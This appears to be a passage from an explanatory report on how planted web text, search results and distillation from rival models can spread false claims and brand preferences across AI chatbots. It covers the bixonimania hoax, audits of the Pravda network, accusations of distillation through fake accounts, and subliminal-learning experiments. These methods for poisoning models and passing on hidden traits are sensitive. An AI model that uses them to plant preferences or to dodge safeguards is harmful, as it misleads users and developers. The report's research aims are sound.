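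The researchers used two methods to estimate which documents influence a model. The first, TrackStar, compares gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's weights. A document scores highly for a question if the two would change the weights in similar ways. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to score 36 passages on animal welfare and 36 on other subjects from the same articles. The animal-welfare passages made up 68% of the five highest-scoring documents for questions about animal welfare, and 52% of those for other questions about the same companies and people.

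The second method, MAGIC, traces a model's training backwards to estimate how much worse the model would predict a question if a particular passage had been missing from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, changing the order each time. In every run, all ten of the most influential passages for questions about animal welfare came from the edits. For other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, which is about what chance would produce.

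Neither result shows that the volunteers' edits changed an existing model. TrackStar ranks the documents that researchers give it, so it doesn't establish that Llama's developers trained on these edits. With MAGIC, the random passages were about other subjects, and any text about animal welfare should help a model predict questions about animal welfare more than those passages would. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need similar text by other writers to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the topic.

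They also fine-tuned one model on the edits and another on the random passages, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the animal-welfare text, perplexity was 8.4 for the model trained on the edits, 12.4 for the one trained on random passages and 11.9 for the original model. Some of the improvement may be memorization because, according to the methods section, the researchers tested the models on the same passages they had used for training, although the abstract describes the text as held-out. None of the tests measured what a chatbot would tell a user.

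Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced leading commercial models. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in those models than in their experiments, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and repeat it during training. But in the fine-tuning experiments, the edits were half of the documents. If the 118 passages have 200 tokens each and a model sees each one nine times, they account for about one in every 70 million tokens when the model trains on 15 trillion. That is about 1/700 of the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tested.

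The researchers also argue that news articles and press releases repeat the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. This is plausible, but the repetition would also make it harder to tell how much the volunteers contributed to the result. All three researchers have ties to animal-welfare organizations, and one belongs to the group that made the edits.

### No test across developers

None of these studies trained several developers' models on the same planted text. Graf and colleagues trained one model design in five sizes on one web collection, Churina and colleagues used only Qwen models, and Brazilek and colleagues used only Llama. It is therefore unknown whether one planted text would shift different companies' models in the same direction, or whether the shift would survive each company's later training. Several deployed chatbots have repeated the same false claims from the web,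 but nobody controlled their training data, and some could look up web pages while answering.

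## A fake disease and other false claims repeated by several chatbots

Several chatbots may repeat the same false claim because their models learned it from similar training text, or because the chatbots looked up the same web page while answering. Users see the same answer either way, but only the first case would show that someone can change several developers' models by publishing on the web.

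### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. The first blog post went online in mid-March 2024, and the papers followed on 26 April and 6 May.

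Anyone who read the papers closely could tell they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper states that it is entirely made up and that its 50 participants do not exist. Osmanovic Thunström said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had Common Crawl in mind and wanted to show her students how web text gets into a model's answers. She had expected so few mentions to have no effect.

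In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Perplexity also treated the condition as real.

Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the condition, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

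### Why the chatbots probably looked it up

The dates make it unlikely that the models had learned the name. At the end of April 2024, the oldest page about bixonimania was less than seven weeks old, and the second paper did not exist yet. Four companies would each have had to collect the page, pretrain a model on it, complete the later stages of training and release the model in that time, a process that normally takes many months.

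At least two of the four chatbots were built around search, and a search tool can find a new page within days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and *A.I.-powered chatbot Perplexity, backed by big names from Google and Meta* (Kahn, 2023) described Perplexity as a search engine with a chatbot interface. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models, so the four chatbots did not run on four independently trained models.

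ChatGPT's answers are harder to explain. According to an early 2024 review republished by BusinessGhana, ChatGPT 3.5 could not access the open internet, although paying users had a version that could search. Smithsonian magazine does not specify which version answered. If it was 3.5, it could not have looked up the pages, and its training data predated them.

A chatbot can also accept an unfamiliar term in a question and guess what it means. Someone who asks whether blue light has given them bixonimania has already supplied the name and the cause. But this kind of guessing cannot explain cases where a chatbot produced the name after being told only the symptoms.

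A later experiment confirms that web search alone can put the same planted text into answers from several companies' chatbots. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids (topics on which the web has little reliable information) and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually as a cited source, and the rate did not differ much between the three products. The questions used the pages' own terms or framing, so more general questions would probably have led to the pages less often.

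To confirm why chatbots repeated claims about bixonimania, researchers would need to know which version of each chatbot answered, whether it searched the web and which pages it found. They could also switch search off and describe the symptoms to a model trained before March 2024 and to its successor. If only the successor produced the name, it probably learned the name in training.

### Citation, retraction and changing answers

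The disease then entered the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of this condition and cited the second fake paper. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published their article, although the reference list includes the "lying loser" name and the fake paper's joke title. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she offers no measurements.

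The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after a Nature reporter asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and states that the authors disagree with the decision.

Chatbots still gave inconsistent answers that month. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT called bixonimania made up on 11 March, while Copilot called it "not widely recognized". A few days later, according to Tangermann, ChatGPT again described the disease as real. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information", which does not explain where the answers came from.

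By 2026, either explanation was possible. Newer models could have learned the name from text published in 2024, and a search could still find the Cureus article, because the retraction came after both of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT could have reversed its answer by chance, because it searched in only one of the two conversations, or because the model had been updated.

Since April 2026, many news articles have described the bixonimania hoax, and both search tools and new training data can include them. A model that now calls the disease fake may be repeating this coverage, so its answer does not show that it would recognise a new hoax.

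### A nonsense phrase that models did learn

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. ZME Science traces it to errors in scanning two papers from the 1950s and reports that it arose again in a separate context. Abel (2025), in *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI*, mentions both the scans and a faulty translation, and reports that more than two dozen published research papers contain the phrase.

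Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia investigated which language models produce the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". One of them, Kevin Witzenberger, told Freethink that OpenAI's GPT-3 does and older models do not (*AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it. GPT-3 had no search tool, so it must have learned the phrase from its training data. Of the three incidents, this is the clearest example of a model learning an error in training.

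The source within that data is less certain. The QUT team examined which datasets were used to train GPT-3 and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. But OpenAI has published only a list of those datasets, not their text. GPT-3 was also far larger than OpenAI's earlier models, so it may have memorised a rare phrase that was in their training data too but that they did not retain. The difference between the models is therefore consistent with the phrase coming from Common Crawl but does not prove that it did.

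Anthropic's model could have learned the phrase from the same web pages, from different copies of the scanned papers, or from the newer research papers that repeat it. The incident shows that a mistake on the web can enter the models of at least two developers, but not that the models learned it from the same page. The small models trained by Graf and colleagues also suggest that completing a familiar string of words is easier than changing an opinion, because ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the preferences planted in them.

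### Claims from the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. In the report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network publishes for AI models more than for human readers. The ten chatbots come from ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral (AIN, *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 2025).

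News coverage sometimes confused training data with the pages that chatbots look up. Meduza (2025) stated in its headline that the network had flooded training data, whereas Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of "retrieved data", meaning those pages. Meduza also cites an earlier report by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, which concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI. The nonprofit called this "LLM grooming", a term that has since become common.

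An academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much lower rates. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 the same 13 questions. They put each question to each chatbot eight times, four from Britain and four from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda website, but only four of these did so to support the false claim.

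They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting as failures some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own figure of 5% is also uncertain, because repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. If one chatbot had consistently failed one more question, eight more answers would have been wrong and the rate would have risen to 7%.

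Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. When reliable news organisations have not covered a claim, a chatbot's search finds mainly the websites that spread it. The counts below differ clearly by type of question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda website |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
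| Narrow claims found mainly on Pravda websites | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This supports the explanation for citations, although nearly all of them came from Copilot, so the pattern depends mainly on one product's search tool. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without citing anything. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not use a Pravda link as support, and Gemini, which gave 14 of the 21, hardly ever cited the network.

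These answers could have come from other websites, training data or guesswork. The researchers consider guesswork unlikely because several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions. Data voids don't rule out deliberate manipulation either. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not it targets them, though Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit them would concentrate on obscure topics.

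In June 2025, chatbots failed 40% of NewsGuard's monthly test of false claims in the news. NewsGuard (2025) gave a similar explanation for these failures, that reliable reports were scarce or appeared later than the false ones.

### More recent audits

NewsGuard's later tests cover a wider range of false news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that 10 chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. It links the increase to real-time web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would previously have declined. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

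NewsGuard ran the most recent test of state propaganda in July 2026 for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It asked six chatbots, all with web access, 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. For example, Russia had shelled a monastery, and all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed it.

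| Test | Claims | Chatbots | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Pravda network | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | News in general | 10 | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | News in general | 11 | More than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | 6 | About 25% |

These figures do not show a trend, because the tests used different claims, chatbots and definitions of failure. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a false claim. In one answer that NPR counted, Meta AI presented a false claim as reported fact and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Half of NPR's questions also assumed that the claim was true, which ordinary users may do less often.

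In August 2025, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims ranged from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder. All the published rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered 30 questions. If so, Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers, but Claude and Inflection's chatbot differed by 14. If these failures came mainly from something all the models had learned, the rates should be closer together. Each company's choice of search results and its instructions for handling them seem to matter more.

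NPR's comparison with ordinary search also suggests that retrieval plays a role. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned websites about as often as search engines listed them, but false claims went unchallenged less often in the chatbots' answers than in the search results. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited such websites more often than its successful answers did.

States may still influence models through training data over longer periods. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom and attributed it to government control of what the media publish. A government would have to influence a large share of the text in a language to have this effect, whereas the false claims in the audits were often only weeks or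 months old.

### How the incidents compare

Taken together, the three incidents provide better evidence that search spreads false claims across companies than that training does.

| | Bixonimania | Vegetative electron microscopy | Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate, as an experiment | Accidental | Probably deliberate |
| Likely route | Search in 2024, unclear by 2026 | Training data | Mostly search |
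| Companies affected | Four | At least two | Up to ten, at very different rates |
| Persistence | About two years, with inconsistent answers | From GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.5 (2024) | Varies as claims and news coverage change |

The amount of text published explains little about how often chatbots drew on it. Two blog posts and two papers led chatbots from four companies to repeat false claims about bixonimania, while the Pravda network published millions of articles and was cited in 8% of the answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected. A search for bixonimania could find no other sources because nobody else had written about it, whereas the Pravda websites compete with extensive reporting on the war in Ukraine.

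The amount of text needed to plant a preference for a brand probably depends on how much has already been written about similar products. Someone promoting a new supplement with an invented name could supply nearly everything a chatbot finds about it. But a new running shoe would compete with years of reviews of Nike and Brooks, so its promoter would probably need far more text to change the chatbot's answer.

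Companies can correct errors from search quickly. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered incorrectly, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. New reporting can also fill a data void without any change to the model. But correcting the source of a learned phrase does not change existing models, and later models may learn it from copies still on the web.

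## Training on other models' outputs: how a preference could pass between developers

A model can pick up a preference from another developer's model by being trained on that model's answers, even if the text that caused the preference is not in its own training data. Few companies disclose training models this way, so most of the public record consists of accusations, mainly by American companies against Chinese ones.

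### Accusations of copying

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each said Chinese companies were collecting its models' outputs in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic gave the most detailed account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

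In June, Anthropic made a larger allegation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives even larger figures from a report Anthropic published in September. The last column gives a rough daily average because the periods differ.

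| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 | Period | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

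For comparison, the SFT data for Olmo 3 contained 2.15 million examples, so Alibaba's alleged total is about 70 times as large. But that total counts exchanges rather than training examples. One programming task may take dozens of exchanges, and a developer may discard most of the answers it collects.

OpenAI said on 30 September that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Earlier that month, three US agencies, including the FBI, had accused six Chinese companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

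The practice may since have become harder. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. In mid-November, Guyot's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) still described Chinese laboratories and companies as organising the collection of answers from ChatGPT and Claude.

### Evidence and replies

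Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The statement describes this evidence without including the records, so outsiders can't check it. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI linked part of the activity it found to people associated with Moonshot but "did not offer hard evidence".

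China's commerce ministry called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, argued that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, since developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to rivals doing it secretly.

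Even if the accounts belonged to these companies, the accusations do not establish how much the answers changed any released model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that hours after a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained its new model, Kimi K3, on OpenAI's outputs. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues from the model's strength that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that distillation from Claude clearly played a part but explains far less than the whole result. These two judgements concern Kimi's abilities. A model could gain little ability from training on a rival's answers and still pick up some of the rival's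 preferences, or gain much ability and pick up few preferences.

### Open use of other developers' models

Some developers state that they train on other models' outputs. The clearest case is the Allen Institute, an American organisation whose public training data for Olmo 3 include answers from both Chinese and American models.

Other developers say they avoid the practice. Microsoft AI (2026) says a design principle of its MAI-Thinking-1 model is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". In 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

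Developers also borrow from each other through open models, whose weights anyone can download. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A company that does this starts with all of the original model's preferences and keeps any that its own training doesn't change.

The record therefore shows influence in both directions. Chinese developers are accused of secretly copying a few leading American models, while the open borrowing includes American use of Chinese models. Secret copying can't explain all the agreement between developers, because models from leading American developers were about as conventional as Chinese ones in Parikh's one-word census, and none of the accusations concerns one American company copying another.

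### What the copied answers could teach

A model trained on a rival's answers would most easily learn preferences that the answers state openly. If the rival recommends Brooks in its answers about running shoes, the model will learn to do the same, just as it would learn any other content.

The requests that Anthropic describes were mostly about programming, data analysis, reasoning and using software tools, so few of the answers would have mentioned running shoes. But writing code can also involve choosing between companies. Catal and colleagues found that some models favour their own developer's cloud services in the code they write, and a student model trained on that code could learn the same preference.

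A developer that trains on another model's outputs can choose which outputs to request. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's writing ability to teach a political position that Claude does not normally take. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, which would let Claude influence a student model as a judge model does.

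The distillation may have covered more than programming. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), Anthropic also accused Chinese developers in its September report of passing their own users' data to Claude for distillation. If that data included everyday questions, the student models could have learned everyday recommendations from Claude's replies.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

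Removing every mention of a brand from the copied answers might not remove the preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't visibly mention it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, but it was mostly absent when teacher and student did not share a starting model.

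A simplified version of the theory shows why the starting model matters. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, consider a teacher and a student that begin with identical weights. Making the teacher prefer owls moves its weights a distance ε in a direction d, where d has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights by δ. The square of the distance between the two models then changes by

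change = |δ|² − 2ε(δ · d)

Here δ · d measures how far the student moved in the teacher's direction. Suppose the models have only two weights, and the teacher moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If the student moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1), its squared distance from the teacher changes by 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35, from 1 to 0.65. Because the student is now closer to the teacher, it becomes slightly more likely to share the preference for owls, although none of its training data was about animals.

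The argument depends on the two models starting with the same weights. If their starting weights differ, the same change to those weights can have unrelated effects, so a model can learn to imitate the numbers without acquiring the preference.

Hatami and colleagues found the effect in models that process images as well as text. Teacher models that preferred a particular animal in photographs were asked to count coloured shapes and write numbers in a range set by the count. Students trained on these numbers chose the preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. Each student started from the same model as its teacher.

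Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the change along this vector, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

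Some preferences did not pass even between copies of one model. The researchers tested 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, they could not make the animal the model's favourite by adding the matching vector directly, and students did not learn to prefer those four either. A preference for an obscure brand might also fail to pass if the model has no strong internal representation of the brand, although the study tested this only with animals.

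### Transfer between different models

Competing developers usually start with different weights, so whether a preference can pass between their models depends on whether transfer requires the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by changing one shared feature at a time. They used small base models from two open families, Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Within each family, some models have the same starting weights but were pretrained on different text or on the same text in a different order. Others have different starting weights but share the text or its order.

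The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to prefer a particular animal.
2. The teacher produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered them.
3. A student trained on the numbers.
4. The researchers measured the probability that the student gave to the animal when asked about its preferences.

The researchers trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the added preference. They repeated the experiment thousands of times with different training settings and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control. They then calculated how much those students had gained over their matching controls.

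| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Olmo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Olmo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
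| Olmo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Olmo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences passed under every condition, so none of the shared features is necessary. Between Pythia and Olmo, 774 runs beat every control. To estimate how many would do so by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times, and 95% of the shuffles produced 229 or fewer such runs.

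The medians of 35.3 and 2.5 points understate how much weaker the transfer between families is, because each covers only the runs that beat every control. Within one Pythia model, nearly half of all runs (half of 97%) beat every control and gained at least 35.3 points. Between Pythia and Olmo, only about 7% of all runs (half of 14%) beat every control and gained at least 2.5 points. A few runs between the two families gained much more, up to 18.9 points.

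In the Olmo family, sharing pretraining text helped preferences pass between models at least as much as sharing starting weights did. Developers who train on much the same web pages might therefore make their models more likely to pick up one another's preferences. But the differences are small, and the same comparison isn't possible with Pythia, because its models all learned from the same text and differed only in its order.

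Transfer between two models can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues studied this by pairing versions of the same Pythia model from different points in pretraining. They could predict most of the variation in transfer by multiplying two scores, one for how well the teacher passes on a preference and one for how readily the student acquires it. A model that learns little from numbers it generated itself may still be an effective teacher for other models.

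### Why earlier tests found so little

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that subliminal learning needs a shared starting model, but much of the difference comes from how sensitive the measurements were. If a student model answers 50 questions and names owls in 10% of its answers, chance alone would typically move that figure by about 4 percentage points, so a gain of 2.5 points would look like no effect. Tang and colleagues could detect smaller gains because they measured the animal's probability directly and compared thousands of runs.

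Cloud and colleagues used chat models, whereas the newer study used small Pythia and Olmo base models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after very long training on the numbers, which also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. A company would probably stop training before that point. Olmo showed transfer without much of this damage.

Blank and colleagues extracted steering vectors for ten traits from both Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 3 7B. They then tested whether adding a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict text that the other model had written under the influence of that trait. Olmo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. This suggests that the two models represent the traits differently. Blank and colleagues state that subliminal learning does not pass between models,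 but this comparison doesn't show what an Olmo student would learn from training on Qwen's numbers.

The two studies disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found it only when they trained a small set of added weights, while Tang and colleagues also found it in Pythia when they trained all of the model's weights. Developers who train all of a model's weights therefore can't assume that doing so prevents subliminal learning.

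The evidence thus suggests that preferences transfer weakly and unreliably through unrelated data between competitors' separately pretrained models. Transfer could be much stronger if two companies build on the same open model and one trains on the outputs of the other's model, because both models start from the same weights.

### Learning from probabilities instead of text

A student learns more from a teacher's probabilities than from its text alone. In another set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student continue passages of ordinary text while the teacher supplied the probability of every possible next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than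 a teacher based on the student's own model did.

The teachers in these experiments had learned to favour bears by training on generated articles that resembled pretraining text. This shows that a preference can pass from text to a teacher and then to a different model in the laboratory, though each teacher had trained on a concentrated set of these articles rather than on a few web comments among trillions of words.

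Some of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers. Even when a passage doesn't mention bears, the teacher may give the word a slightly higher probability, and the student is trained directly on that probability. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten or so most probable tokens, with animal names removed, transfer fell sharply. Almost none remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one.

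Rivals usually can't use this method on closed models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell text answers and not the full list of probabilities behind them. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open model. Developers that distil their own models or someone else's open ones are therefore the most exposed to this kind of transfer. The method works best when the two models divide text into the same tokens.

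### Transfer through ordinary text

Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) developed a method that can pass a trait from a teacher to a different model by training the student on selected DPO pairs. The teacher helps select the pairs from an existing collection but writes none of the answers.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* gives the formula for the selection. Each pair gets a score for how much an instruction such as "You really love owls." strengthens the teacher's leaning towards the preferred answer:

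score = log(p₊ / p₋ with the instruction) − log(p₊ / p₋ without it)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. For example, if the teacher normally finds the preferred answer twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely with the instruction, the score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. The student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs.

One plausible reason a trait can pass between families this way is that different models have meaning in common. Answers that a preference for owls makes more likely may be slightly warmer or focus more on nature, and any model can learn these tendencies from them. A list of numbers depends much more on patterns specific to the model that wrote it.

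*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the method on four public collections, including questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The researchers kept the top 5% of the positively scored pairs from Stack Exchange. One Olmo 2 model served as teacher, scorer and student, so this version did not test transfer between model families. Tang and colleagues cite a few other studies in which preferences passed between families, some through ordinary text and some, more weakly, through numbers.

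These experiments select data to transfer one trait, which ordinary quality filtering doesn't do. However, training data can also carry a trait between developers unintentionally. Olmo 3 learned to give in to users' objections from pairs written by two Qwen models, although the Allen Institute had chosen those pairs to improve the model's answers.

### How far one shift could spread

No one has measured how much each commercial model learns from the others, but a simple calculation can show which assumptions matter. It uses the DeGroot model, an averaging model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed to describe how a group reaches agreement. All the numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

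Suppose four developers' models recommend a brand equally often, and planted text then raises the rate in one of them by 20 percentage points. In each round, every developer releases a new model whose shift is a weighted average of the current ones:

new shift of model i = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + wᵢ₃x₃ + wᵢ₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the current shifts, and wᵢⱼ is the share that model i takes from model j. Each model's four shares, including the share from its own predecessor, add up to 1.

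If all four developers learn equally from one another, every share is a quarter. The next models all have a shift of (20 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 5 points, and the shift stays at 5 points in further rounds. A shift of 5 points could still reverse the order of two closely matched brands.

The shift settles at a higher level if the affected model has more influence. Suppose the leading developer takes 10% from the others' models in each round, and each of the others takes 15% from the leader's. The leader's long-run influence, s, is the value at which these two flows balance:

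s × 0.10 = (1 − s) × 0.15

This gives s = 0.6, so the leader has 60% of the influence, and a 20-point shift in its model eventually becomes a shift of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points in every model.

| Round | Equal influence: affected model | Equal influence: each other model | Leader with 60%: leader's model | Leader with 60%: each other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
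| 2 | 5 | 5 | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 15.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| Settled | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

Copying redistributes the original shift without adding to it, so the average shift, weighted by influence, is the same in every round. After the first round with the leader, for instance, it is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 3 = 12.

Chinese developers are accused of something closer to one-way copying. If the leader took nothing from the others, its influence would be 100%, and the other models would approach the full 20 points. If they took 15% from the leader in each round, they would reach about 11 points after five rounds and 16 after ten. Copying alone could never take any model above 20, because an average can't exceed its largest component.

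If someone instead planted new text before every round, adding another 20 points to one model each time, four equally influential models would rise by 5 points per round, to 5, 10, 15 and so on. Planted text that stays on the web may only hold the first model at 20, which would have a smaller effect. The other three would reach 5, 8.8 and 11.6 points in the first three rounds and eventually approach 20.

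A shift could also grow if training amplified it. If training multiplies a shift by λ each time it passes from one model to another, and the models have equal influence, every model's shift after n rounds is 5 × λⁿ.

| λ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
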